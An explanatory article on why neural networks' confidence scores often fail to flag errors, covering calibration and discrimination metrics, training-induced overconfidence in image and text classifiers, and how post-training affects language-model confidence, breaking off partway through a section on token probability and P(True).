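# Why neural networks' confidence scores often fail to flag their errors, and how to deploy models anyway

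## What a confidence score is and how to tell whether it is any good

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning system attaches to an answer, meant to express how likely the answer is to be right. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph "cat" with a score of 0.93, or a language model might answer a history question and add that it is 80% sure. Engineers use these scores to decide which answers to show, which to pass to a person and which to hold back. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that should rely on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence, and a diagnostic network that should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor.

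Neural networks often attach high scores to wrong answers. Sometimes the scores are too high overall, and sometimes they carry little information about which answers are wrong. A system can have either fault without the other. Most methods for telling these faults apart are older than the networks. One of the most common, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025). The review lists 82 ways of measuring whether probabilities match outcomes.

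### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each possible label. These numbers, the logits, can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$ and $K$ is the number of labels. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network's answer is "cat", the label with the largest probability, and engineers commonly treat that probability as the network's confidence.

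The formula doesn't check confidence against how often the network is right. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence from 0.66 to 0.86, but the answer is still "cat". The probabilities also add up to 1 for any input, so even for a photograph of a lorry, the network divides all the probability among cat, dog and rabbit.

A language model repeats this calculation for each token it writes, a token being a word or piece of a word. At each step, softmax gives a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary. An answer therefore comes with one probability per token, and anyone who wants a single score has to combine them. Multiplying them gives the probability of that exact sequence. Taking the lowest or the average is also common. These methods can give very different scores. For an answer of 20 tokens, 19 with probability 0.99 and one with 0.40, the product is 0.33, the minimum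 is 0.40 and the average is 0.96.

The difficulty is plain in semantic parsing, the translation of a sentence into a program that a computer can run. A text-to-SQL parser writes queries in SQL, the standard language of databases. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, give this example from Spider, a widely used test set: "What are the numbers of all flights coming from Los Angeles?" The correct query is

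```
SELECT flno FROM flight WHERE origin = "Los Angeles"
```

which picks the flight number (`flno`) from each row of the table `flight` whose origin is Los Angeles. If the table also has a column for destinations and the parser writes `destination` where `origin` should stand, the database still returns a tidy list of flight numbers. One token is wrong and the rest are routine, since nearly every query begins with `SELECT`. An average over tokens buries the doubtful one. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme took the minimum instead of the average, on requests to a digital assistant, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy for one model, BART-large, fell from 16.9 percentage points to 6.2. There is no best rule for all data, though. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, found that the product of all the token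 probabilities did better than the average on Spider's short queries and mostly worse on BIRD, a test set with longer ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system has given $n$ answers. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. We can judge the scores by two standards.

The first is calibration, or agreement between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated score satisfies

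$$P(a = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

so that of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Overconfidence is the commonest way to fall short: the average confidence is higher than the share of right answers.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute values. A score that gives every right answer 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01 discriminates perfectly, even though neither number can be read as a probability.

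Researchers visualize calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and plot the accuracy in each bin against its confidence. If the score is calibrated, the plot follows the diagonal. Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for two networks that classify small photographs into 100 classes. The bars for LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, lay close to the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

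Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf the average confidence there. It is the average height of the gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds. Because of the absolute value, an ECE of 0.1 may come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture.

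The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a system reaches 0 only if it gives every right answer 100% confidence and every wrong answer 0%. The score combines calibration and discrimination. Lane gives the standard way to break it down, as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence scores, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers.

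For discrimination alone the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers that pass a threshold against the share of wrong answers that pass it, as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler meaning: it is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it with ties counted as half:

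$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

with $c^{+}$ the confidence of a right answer and $c^{-}$ that of a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores enters the formula. For that reason *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for percentages that a model states in words and for rates of agreement between repeated answers. Neither kind of number has a scale that one can take at face value.

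Two more quantities describe what happens when a system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]\,(1 - a_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score discriminates well, also lowers the risk. Engineers plot this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve.

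### Ten answers, two scores

Take ten queries from a text-to-SQL parser, six right and four wrong, and two ways of scoring them.

| Answer | Right? | Constant score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | yes | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 5 | yes | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 7 | no | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 8 | no | 0.60 | 0.93 |
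| 9 | no | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | no | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The constant score puts all ten answers in one bin. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the ECE is 0. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and all of them are ties, so the AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5.

With ten bins of equal width, the inflated scores also all fall in one bin, from 0.9 to 1. The average confidence there is 0.955 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.355. But the right answer has the higher score in all 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

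| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Inflated score | 0.355 | 0.343 | 1 |

The constant score does better on both ECE and the Brier score, but it is useless for finding errors. A threshold at or below 0.60 lets all ten answers through, including the four wrong ones, and a higher threshold blocks them all. With the inflated score, a threshold of 0.95 lets through only the six correct answers, for a coverage of 0.6 and a selective risk of zero. But an operator who reads the inflated scores as probabilities and asks for "at least 90% sure" gets all ten answers and an error rate of 40%.

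The split of the Brier score shows where the figures come from. For the constant score, reliability and resolution are both 0, and the 0.24 is pure uncertainty. The inflated score has the highest resolution possible here, 0.24, and loses it all to a reliability term of 0.343. (On real data the split needs some grouping of similar scores. Lane points out that when every score is different, resolution and uncertainty cancel whatever the quality of the ranking.)

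"Poor signal" can therefore mean either of two failures, which need different repairs. Someone with a few labelled answers could fix the inflated score by mapping everything above 0.95 to 1 and the rest to 0. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, is a gentler correction of the same kind. No such rule can help the constant score, because any function of a constant is also constant, so finding the errors would take new information.

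Real scores come close to both extremes. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports on probes, small trained predictors, for an uncommon type of language-model failure. Their ECE was below 0.02, which looks excellent, but their AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. The probes had mostly learned how rare the failure was. In experiments by Entezari Maleki and colleagues, the language model GPT-3.5 wrote queries and stated its confidence in each from 0 to 100. AUROC was hardly better than guessing on both test sets, at 0.55 on Spider and 0.56 on BIRD, but ECE rose from 0.26 on Spider to 0.59 on BIRD, the harder of the two.

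Even with an AUROC of 0.8, a model can have to withhold many correct answers to reach a low error rate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published AUROCs for factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions, with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and this share fell below 5% only when the AUROC was 0.95 or higher. The simulation used one particular distribution of scores, so another model with the same AUROC could do somewhat better or worse.

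### What the measures can hide

ECE is the most widely reported measure of calibration and has well-known defects. One is that it depends on the choice of bins. Narrowing the bins in the example to a width of 0.05 puts the inflated score's right and wrong answers in separate bins, with gaps of 0.025 and 0.925, and raises ECE from 0.355 to 0.385 although no score has changed. Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where 15 bins gave an estimate of about 0.02 for a network whose true calibration error was at least twice that.

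Fine bins have the opposite problem. They tend to overstate error because each holds few answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives five answers a confidence of 0.8. Four right answers would match exactly, but by luck there will often be three or five, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. The expected gap for such a bin is 0.13. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins, and ECE was regularly large. To test whether the bias changes decisions, they also compared three methods of correcting confidence on ten image classifiers. The usual ECE gave the same choice of method as their best estimate of calibration error for only three classifiers. Another version of ECE, which puts the same number of answers in each bin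 and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises steadily with confidence, gave the same choice for seven.

Part of this problem can't be fixed, because with continuous scores hardly any two answers share the same confidence. The accuracy at exactly 0.8137 is unknowable unless one assumes that accuracy at nearby scores is similar. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise limit for the squared version of ECE. If the scores range over an interval around some value $c$, then for any estimator there are data on which its expected result is off by at least about $c(1-c)/2$, however large the sample. At $c = 0.5$ that is 0.125. The paper's own measure uses no bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, takes each one's error $a_i - c_i$, and averages the products of neighbouring errors. These products average out to zero if the system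 is calibrated and are positive on average if it is miscalibrated, because neighbouring errors then tend to have the same sign. On average the result never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it is close when accuracy varies smoothly with confidence. Other papers replace the bins with a fitted curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed ECE, and *V-ECE* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate the accuracy at each score.

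ECE also averages over different kinds of questions, a weakness that better estimators do not fix. Suppose that in the ten-answer example, five questions concern a single table and the parser gets all five right, while the other five combine several tables and it gets one right. The constant score of 0.60 is then 0.40 too low for the easy group and 0.40 too high for the hard one. The ECE is still 0, even though the system is badly overconfident for a user who asks only hard questions.

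AUROC can be misleadingly high in a related way, because a score may get most of its AUROC from separating easy questions from hard ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with saved versions of one language model, Marin 8B, on quiz questions from *Jeopardy*. They compared the probability the model gave its top answer with the confidence score from an estimator trained on those same versions. Across all questions, the model's probability had an AUROC of 0.886 and the estimator had 0.890. On questions that one version answered correctly and another did not, where difficulty does not help predict which version is right, the figures were 0.760 and 0.825.

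All the measures so far also require knowing which answers are right. For SQL, the strictest test is exact match, which compares the query word for word with a human-written reference. It fails `x < 5 AND x > 0` if the reference lists the two conditions in the opposite order. Execution accuracy is fairer because it runs both queries and compares the results, but if the reference returns nothing, any query that returns nothing passes. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme scored the same parser, T5-base, both ways on Spider and found it overconfident under both, though noticeably less so under execution accuracy.

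The problem is worse with free text, because a correct answer can take many forms. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 61 of them (91%) used software, often another language model, to mark answers. Only 14 of those 61 had checked the software's marking against human marking. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that researchers can move their preferred confidence score up the rankings by choosing a marking method that suits it.

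Marking errors also do the most harm to the best scores. In the ten-answer example, if the marker wrongly fails answer 1, the inflated score's AUROC drops from 1 to 0.8, while the constant score's stays at 0.5. Ilia and Aziz saw the same pattern when they compared seven confidence scores on the answers of four language models. When people marked Llama 8B's answers to ambiguous questions, the clear best score was the probability that the model gives to its own answer being correct. That score's average rank among the seven was 1.4 with automated markers that agreed well with people, and 6.4 with those that agreed poorly.

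Reference answers written by humans can also be wrong. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026), SQL experts audited 498 examples from BIRD and found mistakes in 52.8% of them. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but its reference query also counts kindergarten. When Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, the measured accuracy of one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%. If CHESS had given each of its queries a confidence of 0.80, it would have looked overconfident by 18 points before the correction and almost perfectly calibrated after it.

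## How training makes image and text classifiers overconfident

Much of the overconfidence that researchers found in image classifiers in the 2010s came from ordinary training, which keeps raising a network's confidence after it already classifies its training examples correctly. Faulty reference answers can make a sound confidence score look bad, but they don't explain this overconfidence. Several recent image models are instead underconfident on pictures like those they were trained on. Even inflated scores usually help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

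### Why the loss keeps falling as the logits grow

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, to reduce a quantity called the loss. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy. On one training example it is

$$\ell = -\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss would be 0 only at $p_y = 1$, which softmax never quite reaches.

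With two labels, the probability depends only on the margin $m$, which is the correct label's logit minus the other's:

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \ell = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

A classifier gives the right answer whenever the margin is above 0. Raising the margin further doesn't change the answer, but it still lowers the loss. Training can also scale up all the margins at once, because doubling every weight and bias in the last layer doubles every logit.

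This does no harm on the training examples, where the confident answers are right. On new examples some of them are wrong. Suppose a network gets all its training images right but only 90% of new ones, and that its chosen label always leads by the same margin. For three margins, the confidence and the average loss are:

| Margin | Confidence | Loss on training images | Loss on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
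| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.602 |

The loss on new images is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9. But training minimizes only the loss on the training images, which keeps falling as the margin grows, so the margin keeps growing towards 6 and beyond. At a margin of 6, the network gives the same answers and one in ten is still wrong, but its confidence in each is 0.998.

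For linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results, this growth provably never ends. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this for training data that some set of weights classifies perfectly. Scaling up those weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Under gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, the weights grow like $\log t$ after $t$ steps while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. The weights and logits therefore roughly double between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. Meanwhile, the dividing line between the classes drifts towards the position farthest from the nearest training examples, which helps explain why long training can improve accuracy on new data even after the training error is zero. The proof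 covers deep networks only in a restricted case. It also doesn't establish how confident a model will be when training stops, only that further training pushes confidence up.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, for 350 passes through the data. After pass 150, when they cut the step size by a factor of ten, the average loss on test images began to rise, and ECE rose with it. The whole increase in loss came from misclassified images, while the loss on the others kept falling. The network's probabilities became more concentrated on one label, whether its answer was right or wrong. The last layer's weights also grew, and between passes 150 and 250 they became larger than those of three comparison networks, whose loss function put less emphasis on examples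 already classified with confidence.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error, the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest points at different times during training. Engineers often keep the version of a network with the lowest total loss on held-out data. That version is a compromise between the two errors, so its probabilities still need correcting and it isn't the best at telling classes apart.

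Berta and colleagues also show why the two can diverge, using a linear classifier for two equally common classes whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread. The classifier's error rate depends only on the direction of its weight vector, but its confidence also depends on the vector's length. For each direction that does better than chance, exactly one length gives perfect calibration, and training doesn't necessarily produce that length.

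### The 2017 experiments

Lane traces the recent surge of interest in calibration to the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. Twelve years before it, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found neural networks typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues trained much larger networks on six collections of images, and others on four text-classification tasks, and computed ECE with 15 bins. A selection of their results:

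| Data | Network | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 10.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 3.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.44% |
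| 20 News (articles, 20 topics) | Deep averaging network | 8.02% |
| Reuters (articles, 8 topics) | Deep averaging network | 0.85% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | TreeLSTM | 6.63% |

The Wide ResNet had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of 72%. This 15-point gap equals its ECE, so almost all of its miscalibration was overconfidence. The two ECEs below 1% come from easy tasks, on which the networks were wrong only 2% to 3% of the time. Relative to the number of errors, calibration on those tasks was about as poor as on the others.

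To find out what had changed since the days of LeNet, Guo and colleagues varied four features of the networks:

- **Depth.** In ResNets with 64 filters per layer, ECE grew substantially as they added layers.
- **Width.** In ResNets of 14 layers, ECE grew as they added filters to each layer.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique rescales the signals inside a network during training. In a six-layer network it raised ECE while slightly improving accuracy, whatever the other training settings.
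- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, which engineers had come to use less. As Guo and colleagues strengthened it in a 110-layer ResNet, ECE kept falling well past the point of best accuracy.

The weight-decay result fits the mechanism best, because penalizing large weights stops them from growing without limit. The depth and width results fit too, since a larger network more easily classifies all its training data correctly, after which training can lower the loss only by raising confidence. Guo and colleagues had no firm explanation for the batch normalization result, and they did not claim to have shown causation for any of the four factors.

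Guo and colleagues also tracked a 110-layer ResNet during training on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. The most accurate version of such a network is therefore also overconfident, though they could remove most of the excess confidence afterwards by temperature scaling.

A classifier doesn't have to be large to be overconfident. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression, a linear classifier for two labels, is overconfident even with plenty of data. They assume that the labels follow a logistic model, so the classifier has exactly the right form, and that the number of examples $n$ is much larger than the number of weights $d$ (one of their simulations used 2,000 examples and 100 weights). Whenever the classifier gives a label a probability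 above 0.5, the true probability is lower, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

The cause is estimation error. The fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction, so the classifier's score misses part of what determines the label. Averaging over the missing part moves the true probability towards 0.5, but the classifier's reported probability doesn't account for this. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, no penalty on the weights, and $n$ and $d$ growing in proportion. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the classifier is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident. Bai and colleagues also constructed a replacement for the logistic curve that makes the classifier underconfident at some probabilities, so overconfidence is not inevitable even in this simple setting.

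### Confidence far from the training data

A good classifier should spread its probability evenly over the labels when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks does the opposite. A ReLU network passes its internal signals through the function $\max(0, t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to 0. By their theorem, multiplying almost any input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$ makes the network's confidence in one of the labels tend to 1.

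The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region every unit stays either on or off, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$.
2. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray. The ray cannot leave a region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one.
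3. In that last region, the logit for label $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$ and $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ multiplies it with $x$ entry by entry and adds up. Let $k^*$ be the label with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x\rangle$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks to 0 as $\alpha$ grows and the probability goes to 1. This requires only that no two rows of $V$ are identical, and identical rows would be very unusual in a trained network. With two labels, if the top logit's lead grows by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$, confidence is about 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$ (ignoring the constants). Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature slows the rise, but confidence still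 approaches 1.

Softmax alone does not cause overconfidence. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to the training examples, become uncertain far from all the examples, as one would want. Their logits go to 0 there, so each of $K$ labels gets a probability close to $1/K$.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so a picture cannot be multiplied by an arbitrary number. Hein and colleagues checked how much this matters by scaling up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then forced the scaled noise back into the permitted brightness range, and the networks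 were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images. Real pictures from outside the training categories had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test images and 80% on house numbers.

The proof doesn't apply as it stands to many newer image models, because they use smooth functions in place of ReLU and rescale their internal signals for each input.

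### Newer image models

By 2021 the trend that Guo and colleagues had described no longer held for the best image classifiers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer were among the best calibrated, and both were also highly accurate. The Vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them with an architecture first built for language. Neither model uses the sliding filters of convolutional networks like ResNet.

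Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the larger model had a lower error rate (11.8% versus 19.4%) but a higher ECE (0.017 versus 0.010). Neither model size nor the amount of earlier training data fully explained the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet that had first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the differences between families came from architecture.

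*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Unlike the overconfident models of 2017, the newer models were underconfident.

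The older and newer models also responded differently to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is used on. Hekler and colleagues tested them on three variants of ImageNet. The first added 19 kinds of damage to the images, such as blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. As severity rose, all the models made more errors. The older models' ECE also rose, in line with earlier benchmarks such as Ovadia and colleagues' from 2019, but the newer models' ECE fell. On the second, ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On the third, ImageNet-A, the newer models' ECE hardly changed, while the older models' calibration got much worse. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so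 the ResNet was bound to do badly on it.

Shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, so a model that starts out underconfident becomes well calibrated before it becomes overconfident. The newer models' ECE can therefore fall even if they don't detect unfamiliar pictures and lower their confidence by the right amount. Minderer and colleagues had described this effect four years earlier in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the one markedly underconfident family in their comparison. Results for EVA also fit this explanation. When Hekler and colleagues corrected its confidence on clean images, the correction raised its ECE on the two most severe levels of damage, by 0.018 and 0.034 with temperature scaling.

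One likely source of underconfidence is label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct label somewhat below a probability of 1. With two labels and targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct label has a probability of 0.9, or a margin of 2.2, so training doesn't push the logits further apart. If the network then gets 97% of new images right, it is underconfident by 7 points. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in the 2021 comparison trained with label smoothing. When Minderer and colleagues trained one network with different amounts of label smoothing, more smoothing lowered its confidence.

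Hekler and colleagues' models differ in architecture, earlier training data and training methods all at once, so their results do not isolate the cause. *UniJev* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about several kinds of input, has a closer comparison. A model with 9 billion parameters was overconfident on every kind of input after training on hard labels, which put all the probability on one answer, and underconfident after training on soft labels, which spread it out. One soft-label model had an average confidence of 75.3% and an accuracy of 79.2%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy varied with the kind of input. On images, about half its answers had a confidence between 90% and 95%, and nearly all of those were right. On text, its few answers with a confidence above 95% were right only 70% of the time.

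Results from ImageNet also transfer poorly to medicine. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were now more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. When they degraded the skin photographs, ECE rose with the error rate for all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The newer models' stability on ImageNet therefore seems to come less from their design than from long training on many similar pictures. A hospital can't infer from an ImageNet result whether its own classifier will be overconfident or underconfident.

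### Inflated scores can still rank errors

With two labels, multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes how inputs rank by confidence. With more labels, the ranking can change somewhat. An overconfident classifier may therefore still rank its right answers above its wrong ones, as the inflated score does in the ten-answer example.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well a simple detector, the largest softmax probability, identifies such examples. They used several kinds of classifiers, from image networks to a linear model for film reviews.

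| Data | Error rate | Average confidence in wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 11.9% | 74% | 0.82 |

The third column is alarming if the scores are read as probabilities, but the AUROCs are all far above 0.5. Flagging low-confidence answers would still catch many correct ones, because errors are rare. On CIFAR-10, about 43% of the answers flagged this way are wrong, averaged over all thresholds, compared with 5% if answers were flagged at random.

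The same score also helped detect unfamiliar inputs. The digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise, yet its scores separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90. The method worked worst when the new data resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label each word in *Wall Street Journal* articles as a noun, verb and so on, then gave it blog posts. It averaged 93% confidence on the posts, and its scores separated blog words from newspaper words with an AUROC of only 0.61.

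These figures describe small networks from a decade ago, and Hendrycks and Gimpel offered their method as a baseline, which others soon beat on unfamiliar images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters each image to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. It still relies on the softmax output, so it cannot catch the distant inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem, on which confidence approaches 1.

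The baseline also fails if the scores are so inflated that they hardly differ. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a case close to this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that gives written answers to questions about pictures. On 2,000 questions about photographs, its average confidence was 0.999 and its accuracy was 55.6%, for an ECE of 0.443. Every answer had a confidence of at least 0.9. These scores are about as little use for finding errors as the constant score in the ten-answer example. Part of the reason may be that the answers were very short and the model had been tuned to follow instructions, which can concentrate nearly all the probability on a single token whether or not it is right.

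## How language models come to overstate their certainty

A language model is usually fairly well calibrated after pretraining, its first stage of training, and later training tends to make it overconfident. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model can continue any text but has had no special training as an assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good responses, on people's choices between pairs of responses, and on tasks that software can mark as right or wrong. This post-training often makes the model more accurate as well as more helpful. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was almost certain of every answer, had been post-trained.

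### Token probability, P(True) and stated confidence

A language model can produce at least three confidence scores for the same answer, and they often disagree.

Token probability is the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of a single letter. For longer answers, it mixes certainty about the facts with certainty about the wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "The capital of France is Paris". The most likely answer has a probability of only 0.5, although the three answers that name Paris add up to 0.9. Token probability is also misleading when the model reasons in writing before it answers. As Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, once the reasoning has named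 option C, the letter C is almost certain to follow. This happens even when the reasoning is unsound.

P(True) avoids the problem of wording. The model receives a question with a proposed answer and is asked whether the answer is true, and the probability it assigns to the token "true" serves as its confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it by having a model with 52 billion parameters judge its own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks. The larger models in the paper were also well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, though replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration.

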